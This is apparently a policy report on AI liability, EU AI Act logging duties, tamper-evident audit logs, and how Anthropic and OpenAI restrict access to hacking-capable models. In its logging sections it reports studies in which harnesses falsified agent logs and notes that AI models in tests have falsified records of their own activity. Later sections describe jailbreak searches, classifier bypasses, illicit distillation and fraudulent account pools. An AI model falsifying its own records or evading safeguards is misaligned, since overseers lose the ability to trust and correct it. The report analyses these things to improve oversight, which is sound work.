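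The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and a third party's contribution to the harm, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A resident who fell ill after an attack on a water plant could therefore try to sue the developer of the model that the attacker used. A court would still have to decide whether a model is defective because a persistent user can get it to help with a crime. The utility could not claim under these rules, which compensate only individuals.

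A narrow liability rule would probably work better than making developers liable for every AI-assisted attack. A developer would be liable if it ignored strong warning signs on its own service, such as an account whose requests its model had repeatedly refused as malicious. It would have a defence if it had looked for such signs and acted promptly. The law would also have to require developers to keep the relevant records, because otherwise they could avoid liability by deleting the evidence.

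Under such a rule, the victims of the Mexican campaign would have an arguable claim against Anthropic. The rule would not help the American towns that lost water pressure in July unless someone showed that the attackers had used a model. The towns may have a better claim against whoever connected their controllers to a modem without a proper password.

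## Record-keeping duties and audit logs

A developer can be held responsible for ignoring warning signs only if someone recorded them. The EU's AI Act requires such records only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the requirement will not apply before December 2027.

### What the Act requires

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the operator need to monitor the system in use. The article lists exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified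 the result. A company that sells AI for water plants must decide for itself which events are relevant.

Articles 19 and 26(6) govern how long providers and operators must keep logs. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for operators. Both may have to keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, and data protection law can override the minimum.

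The words "under their control" leave a gap when someone runs an agent on a personal computer. *Right to History* (2026) points out that Article 12 assumes a central provider. Here, one person is the provider, operator and overseer at once, and no company holds a second copy of the log.

Under *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu), a national authority can demand a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Operators have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. None of these articles gives journalists or residents who lose their water supply access to the logs.

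### Which AI in a water plant counts

The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. A system that monitors water pressure can qualify, but one used solely for cybersecurity does not.

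In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety function. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Omnibus excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the resulting category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

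The logging rules seem to apply to an AI agent that adjusts a town's pumps to save electricity. The definition has two alternative tests, and one covers any component whose failure endangers health or property, as this agent's would if it let the pressure collapse. A provider that wants to avoid the paperwork can still argue that the agent only optimises performance and so falls outside the rules, and the utility may not discover the disagreement until after an accident.

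Most of the misuse in the earlier cases falls outside these rules. Claude was not a safety component when an intruder used it against Monterrey's water utility, so Article 12 would not have required a log of that attack. Article 12 also would not have required xAI to log changes to Grok's system prompt, because a general chatbot is not on the high-risk list. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, so a European version of the Malaysian platform would need logs, but its owner would keep them.

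### Later dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include water supply. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

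Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Utilities replace equipment so slowly that some plants could run unlogged AI well into the 2030s. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which may cover some municipal utilities.

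The standards matter because Article 12 is so general. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the law, so engineers will probably build to the standard rather than to the article. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that, in September 2026, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

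### A tamper-evident log, worked through

Six months of logs are of little use if the company under investigation can quietly edit them. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and a small change to the text produces a different one. The log computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

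h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here entry(i) is the entry at position i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose the pump agent changes a pump's speed five times in one night. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new speed and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1 and the first speed is 40, so the first hash is 7 × 1 + 40 = 47. The second speed is 55, so the second hash is 7 × 47 + 55 = 384. The third speed is 95, so the calculation gives 7 × 384 + 95 = 2,783, and the third hash is 783.

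| Entry | Logged action | Original hash | Hash if entry 3 reads 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, pump set to 40% | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 02:10, pump set to 55% | 384 | 384 |
| 3 | 02:20, pump set to 95% | 783 | 753 |
| 4 | 02:30, pump set to 60% | 541 | 331 |
| 5 | 02:40, pump set to 45% | 832 | 362 |

Running the pump at 95% bursts an old pipe, and someone at the utility later changes entry three to 65%. If they leave the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the third one gets 753 instead of the recorded 783 and knows to check that entry. A more careful forger also recalculates the last three hashes. The log is then consistent, and nobody who has only the log can tell that it is false.

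The forger fails if the utility sent the last hash, 832, to a regulator that night. The altered log ends in 362, so the regulator knows that somebody changed the log. It does not know which entry changed or what the original speed was, unless it also has a backup copy or some earlier hashes. The regulator also can't detect a change made before the hash went out, which is a good reason to send hashes often.

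The toy function would be easy to cheat, because a forger could adjust a second entry until the log ended in 832 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes memory software for AI agents, applies SHA-256 to the fields of each entry together with the previous hash. To check the log, the software goes through the entries in order and stops at the first mismatch. It also stores the number of entries and the last hash in a separate file, to detect when someone has cut entries off the end. But the file is on the same machine as the log, and an intruder who controls the machine could rewrite both, so the paper does not treat the file as a substitute for an outside witness.

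### What an intact chain can miss

If the agent had run the pump at 95% and never written entry three, the other four entries would still have formed a valid chain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on coding agents. The harness, which is the software that runs an agent and calls tools on its behalf, usually writes the agent's log as well. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others, and all 28 false logs passed its hash-chain check.

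Logs can have gaps even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model. It had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

A log can also accurately record false information. If a broken sensor reports low pressure, the agent speeds up the pump and the log shows a sensible response. An attacker could cause this deliberately. The scripts that American agencies warned about in August 2026 could change a controller's memory, and an agent that relied on that controller would have no way to detect the change.

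Shared accounts also make it hard to establish who took an action. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of an agent whose log contains three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Small utilities where several shifts share one password would have the same difficulty tracing pump commands.

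Agents also often record the approvals they receive. For another email in Zhao's example, the agent's chat window shows a confirmation, apparently from an employee, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The confirmation shows only that the agent's software logged a click under that employee's name. In tests, AI models have falsified records of their own activity, so an agent's statement that someone approved an action is weak evidence.

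Reading a log more carefully doesn't help much in detecting whether someone has altered it. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models to judge whether each copy was genuine. The human panels, voting by majority, caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones. One model caught 85% of the altered logs but also suspected 42% of the genuine ones. The model that was best at telling altered logs from genuine ones caught about half of the altered logs.

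### Keeping a second record

The obvious remedy is a second record that the agent cannot write to. Dai and colleagues built one that logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file it changed. They then compared the two records, treating anything missing from the agent's log as an omission and anything found only in that log as suspect.

In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and did not flag any of the 84 genuine logs as containing invented material. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine logs under the exceptions the researchers had specified in advance. They reduced that to one by adding exceptions after seeing the data. All the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so nobody knows how well the method would work for an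 agent that runs a plant for months.

The second record also helps detect false inputs. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to report failed software tests to the model as passed. A test failed in 11 of those runs, and each time the record of programs showed the failure, while the record of the model's traffic contained the false result. For the pump agent, the equivalent would be a separate pressure gauge whose readings do not pass through the agent.

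Zhao proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose a utility claims that a person approved every pump change, and the agent's log shows five approved changes. Those may have been the only changes, or the agent may have made a sixth without approval and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of reading it can establish that the claim is true. Adding hashes or signatures doesn't help, because they protect only the changes that were logged.

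Such a claim is easier to disprove, because one unapproved change is enough if the record of approvals is complete. If the utility has lost part of that record, nobody can tell whether the claim is true, and Zhao recommends that auditors report exactly which missing record would have settled the question.

Article 12 does not require a second record. Zhao proposes using technical guidance to ask each operator to name an independent source for every type of consequential action and routinely compare it with the log. This would improve the EU's rules more than a longer retention period would, because keeping an incomplete log for two years would not add the missing entries. For a water plant, the independent source could be a gateway that every command to the pumps must pass through. Either the utility's staff or an outside auditor could compare the records.

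### Identifying the agent and whoever authorised it

Even a complete record of pump commands doesn't help much if it shows only that "admin" sent them. Several research proposals would therefore give each AI agent an identifier that links its actions to the person or organisation responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed this in 2024, together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Tobin South and colleagues argued in 2025 that other parties should also be able to verify who authorised an agent to act.

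The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has begun turning such ideas into a specification. According to Zhao, its September 2026 draft builds on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. A server separate from the agent issues each permission, and a click in the agent's window does not count as authorisation. The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records.

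However, the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to change a pump's speed, without recording that it asked for 95%. The draft is also unfinished and creates no legal duty.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that gives a fuller list of what to log, including the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it used, what it did and whether the action complied with policy. The guidance also recommends writing each entry as the event happens, since an agent that reconstructs its log after a job has more opportunity to leave things out.

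Where several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would make the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their logs consistent. Handovers between people also need to be recorded. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, such as two people each believing that the other was supervising the system. A log of the agent's actions also doesn't show who at the developer approved its release, so that approval needs a separate record.

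Criminals will not register their agents, but identifiers are still useful against them because a utility can refuse commands from any agent that lacks a valid one. Identifiers offer less protection when an intruder hijacks a legitimate agent, as the thieves at Binance did with the exchange's own tool. The agent's credentials would be genuine, and the log would attribute its actions to the victim.

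### Logs held by cloud and model companies

An intruder can delete the logs on a machine they control but not the copies that a cloud host or model developer keeps. In their main test, Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's stored copies of all 708 exchanges between the harnesses and its model, and every copy exactly matched the researchers' own outside record. The developer's copy could therefore expose an operator who had falsified both the agent's log and the second record.

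Ansari describes a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues to give cloud companies a formal role in AI governance, including keeping records and verifying what their customers do. A related proposal would make cloud companies run know-your-customer checks. Researchers designed these ideas mainly for training large models, where a few easily identified customers rent huge numbers of chips for weeks. Everyday use involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other software, and nobody has worked out in detail how the checks would operate there.

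Retention periods are another weak point. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover every company that supplies a model. Under its 30-day default, OpenAI would normally have deleted logs from the first weeks of the Mexican hacking campaign before Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, unless it had set them aside.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The strongest argument against longer retention is that these logs record what users say as well as what the AI system does. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political views. A company that stored every conversation for six months would hold material that a blackmailer would pay for, and a government could search it for everyone who had asked about a protest. People who know this may stop asking about sensitive subjects. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy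 much more directly than monitoring model training does, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

If an AI agent shows the same identifier to a bank, a clinic and a newspaper, they can combine what they know about its owner. Agents could use a different identifier with each service, and the issuer could reveal an owner only in response to a lawful demand, but the issuer would then know a great deal about those owners.

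Businesses have their own reasons to object, since logs can reveal system prompts, suppliers' names and the settings of an industrial process. A water plant's log is also a security risk, because an intruder who stole it would learn which commands the pumps accept and how staff respond to alarms. The law requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, but an intruder could still steal it from them.

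A small utility would probably find it easier to store a second record than to find someone to compare the records and investigate the differences. Dai and colleagues estimate that in their main test the second record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, though theirs was 2.78 times the size. Their software was about 230 lines long, plus a short set of rules for each log format. The utility would also have to decide what happens when logging fails. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* lets the agent carry on if it cannot save the latest hash to the separate file, which is reasonable for an office assistant, but an agent that controls a town's pumps should probably hand over to a person.

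The unexplained edit to Grok's prompt and the stalled Malaysian inquiry both suggest that good logs are very useful to investigators. Most of their usefulness comes from records of actions, such as an edited prompt or a command to a pump. These records contain far less personal information than full conversations, so it makes sense to keep them for longer. Zhao likewise recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check a specific claim.

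Keeping logs only briefly limits how much a thief or an official can find, but many investigations start late, as the one into the Reddit experiment did. A sensible compromise is to delete routine logs quickly and let an authority order a company to preserve those relevant to a case. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a power of this kind over the systems it supervises, which include AI built into very large platforms such as X. National authorities generally still supervise critical infrastructure. A company can delete old entries without breaking a hash chain, as long as it keeps the last hash before the cut and has lodged it with an outsider.

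Encrypted storage protects logs from thieves if the key is stored separately. A company can compute the hashes from the encrypted entries, so a regulator who cannot read the log can still check that nobody has changed it. Encryption does not protect users from whoever holds the key. If the company and an independent body each held half of the key, neither could read the log alone, although this would slow down an urgent investigation.

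If a warrant were required, authorities would need a judge's approval to see the logs. EU law requires only a reasoned request for a provider's logs. The AI Office needs a judge's permission only for on-site inspections, and only where national law demands it. Even then, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. These rules seem adequate for records of pump commands, but they are too weak for private conversations. To obtain those, an authority should have to name a suspect or a specific offence and convince a court that it needs them.

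A warrant requirement would not restrain a company that already holds the conversations and the only key to them. Its staff could look up a critic or a competitor without asking a judge, and the only record would be in the company's own access log.

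## Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model

An AI developer decides who may use its models. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic instead chose about 50 organisations to receive the model through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic was worried about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to search first so they could repair such flaws before attackers exploited them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*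 (2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

The eleven launch partners were all based in the United States. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

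On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the partner's software could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

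This is a sensible way to share out a scarce tool. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, including people outside Glasswing. But the criterion gives low priority to a town's water utility, because its failure would harm only the town.

No independent body approved the list. The US government had some influence over it, apparently informally. In the spring, the White House opposed a plan to add some 70 organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later it added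 twice as many organisations as the White House had reportedly opposed. It isn't publicly known whether officials had changed their minds or what Anthropic had offered them.

Anthropic limited the model to a short list of partners, but Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a small group outside that list had gained access soon after launch, partly through a contractor. The group apparently did not intend to attack anyone.

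### One model with two sets of filters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but they differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. Fable's classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking classifiers.

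A classifier can't detect the intentions behind a request. A programmer testing a payroll system for security holes may type the same words as a thief looking for them. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* makes the same point in its title. Even so, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

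The safeguards held up well in tests before the release. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. In late June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

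Filters check one exchange at a time, so Anthropic also looks for attacks spread over many requests. To do this, it keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It logs each time an employee views the stored data, which helps deter staff from snooping, but Anthropic keeps that log itself.

### Applying for fewer refusals

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to pick them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the Glasswing partners moved into the top one. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which has two tiers.

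| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
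| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, with access to specialised hacking models |

An individual applying to Anthropic must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration number. For the Red Team tier, it also needs evidence that it does this kind of work, such as staff certifications or a recent test report with the client's secrets removed. It must declare that it runs background checks and uses phishing-resistant login methods. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It reviews every Specialized application jointly with the US government and sets no deadline for these.

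OpenAI began with a more open approach than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identity. Willison (2026) pointed out that the best tools still required a separate application, so the two companies' approaches differed less than it seemed.

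OpenAI's own access tiers differ widely. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale. In tests on advanced security requests, the specialised model for Red members answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while the general model answered 2% for Blue members and 1.5% for ordinary users. Blue membership therefore makes almost no difference for the most sensitive work, though it may help considerably more with the more routine defence it is meant for.

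The two companies have since moved closer together. OpenAI now requires individual members to log in with a physical security key and keeps the standard filters on its newest models for Blue members. It forbids members to resell their access and does not let a customer buy approval. It also weighs whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion vague enough to justify almost any decision. Anthropic's criteria are more specific, but it reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Neither company's published rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

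### Ten thousand false alarms

Most users never apply to either programme, so the companies have to find dangerous users among millions of ordinary accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and a detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. These figures are invented, and a real detector would probably do worse.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 honest accounts, which is about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

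99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

If the company automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about 100 honest customers for each attacker, and the attackers could open new accounts. Many of the honest customers would be security staff, because their work looks the most like an attack, and some might be responding to a real attack when they lost access.

An identity check does less damage to wrongly flagged users, but if 5% of the honest users refused or had no suitable document, about 500 would still lose access. Some attackers would pass with a stolen or borrowed identity, and others with their own, because the check can't detect what they intend to do. It is still useful because it makes a second account harder to open and gives investigators a name.

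A person could review the flagged accounts before the company acts. At ten minutes each, 10,100 reviews would take one employee about 42 working weeks. A large developer can handle that many alarms in a year, but not every day. A second detector with the same accuracy would cut the list to about 98 attackers and 10 honest users if its errors were independent of the first's. In practice, both would probably wrongly flag the same security researchers.

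The company could also search for attackers in a smaller group. If all 100 attackers were among 50,000 accounts that ask for help with hacking, the original detector would raise only about 50 false alarms, and two alarms in three would be real. This is a good argument for separate tiers, although the detector would surely make more mistakes among people whose daily work resembles an attack. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate users in this group, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

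How strongly a company should respond to a flagged request depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong. Passing the request to a weaker model does little harm to an honest user, so Anthropic can do it often. A ban should require much stronger evidence, such as a pattern of requests over several weeks or a link to a known group.

### What Anthropic's record of misuse can show

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic found only one case of abuse involving Fable or the Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means secretly training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. The culprit was apparently Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because the filters spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged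 weaker.

This is encouraging because a well-resourced developer tried to get round the filters and then stopped. But Zhipu switched to another provider, so the filters may have protected Fable more than anyone else.

The absence of other cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of that period, partly because a US government order took it offline for most of June. Mythos Preview had been in use since April, but its only known users were organisations that Anthropic had approved and a small group that got in through a contractor, whereas older Claude models were on sale throughout. Anthropic may also have missed cases or not yet finished investigating them, and it was judging the safeguards of its own flagship product. However, the 30-day retention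 rule gave it a better view of Fable's users than it had of some customers on older models.

The cases Anthropic did find show how people get past the outer layers. It does not offer its models in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but users there disguised their location, opened accounts in bulk under false identities or used credentials stolen from real customers. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of this, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It traced one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. When it banned them, the traffic moved to a second pool. The operator of another banned service was back within days.

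Stolen credentials are especially hard to guard against because the real customer has already passed the identity check. One thief used a victim's key for about three weeks. This is a good reason for Anthropic to make approved security teams replace their keys at least every seven days, and for both companies to favour login credentials that are hard to steal.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and checks on cloud customers

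None of these layers works on a model that people can download. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its parameters on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the model led open-weight models on an independent index of progress.

Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed less than a sixth of the improvement. Unlike filters and bans, removing training data still has some effect after the model is downloaded, but a skilled user could train the missing material back in.

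One test score does not show that Kimi can do what Mythos can, but the gap may be closing quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and it warned that they might release them without safeguards. It also accuses Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in making this accusation. If the accusation is true, weak checks on Claude's users helped to improve models that have no checks.

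Restricting Mythos therefore gave defenders a temporary head start. How much they gained depends on how quickly they could use it. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and confirming and repairing them had become the slow part. An attacker with a downloaded model could still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired.

Know-your-customer checks at cloud companies could fill part of the gap. Egan and Heim, as Ansari recounts, argue that the US government should require these checks for customers who develop advanced AI. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it. If a cloud company had to find out who was behind a shell company, it might turn away a known criminal group, or at least be able to tell the police who had paid.

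The checks would miss anyone who owned enough hardware, used a smaller model or rented from a company in a country without the rule. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models have made control through cloud companies partly obsolete, which seems right. The cloud company would also learn who its customer was but not what the customer was doing. To find that out, it would have to monitor the machines it rents out, which would lead to false alarms and a loss of privacy. The checks are probably worth having for large rentals, where there are few customers to check and each can do more damage.

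### Who gets to defend themselves

For two months after the launch of Glasswing, organisations lobbied Anthropic to let them in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which two AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos from the first day, while a start-up competing with them probably did not. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, were also among the first organisations given access. They run a large share of the world's software, which could explain why Anthropic chose them. There is no evidence that it chose them because they were investors, but outsiders had no way to check.

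Anthropic's best defence is that any other choice in April would have been worse. A public release without adequate filters would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and vetting every applicant would have taken months that defenders needed. Anthropic also acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. The programme it opened in October is much fairer, because the criteria are public and independent researchers can apply.

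Anthropic's access policy still gives it a say in which security products can exist. Approved firms may use Claude to do security work for their customers, but they can't yet sell a product that lets customers query the less restricted model directly. Anthropic's own staff don't need outside approval to use that model. Some writers see this kind of exclusive access as a possible route to political power.

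Money is now less of an obstacle. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits to defenders with few resources and started a pilot for the water sector, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits, mainly for developers of open-source software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Security requirements may be harder for a small utility to meet. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier requires phishing-resistant logins and prohibits long-lived access keys. These rules are reasonable because a thief could use a poorly protected account to attack other utilities, but a small town would probably need a regional security team to apply and do the work for it.

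The lack of an appeal would be fairly easy to fix. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Six months later, Anthropic was still making decisions on the lower tiers by itself. An independent body could start by hearing complaints from rejected applicants, without vetting every applicant itself.

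Foreign governments have a more serious problem, because the US government takes part in reviews for the top tier. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly gained access to Mythos in the June expansion (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA had lost its access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos could still use the preview version.

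## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

ENISA lost its access because of an order the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

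### From a voluntary review to a ban

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer that took part could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" received the model, and the government would help choose those partners.

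Under section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order relied on none. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

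Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic took both models offline within hours and left its older ones running.

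On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. The list included more than 100 organisations, some of them federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

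### How a prompt became an export

American export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

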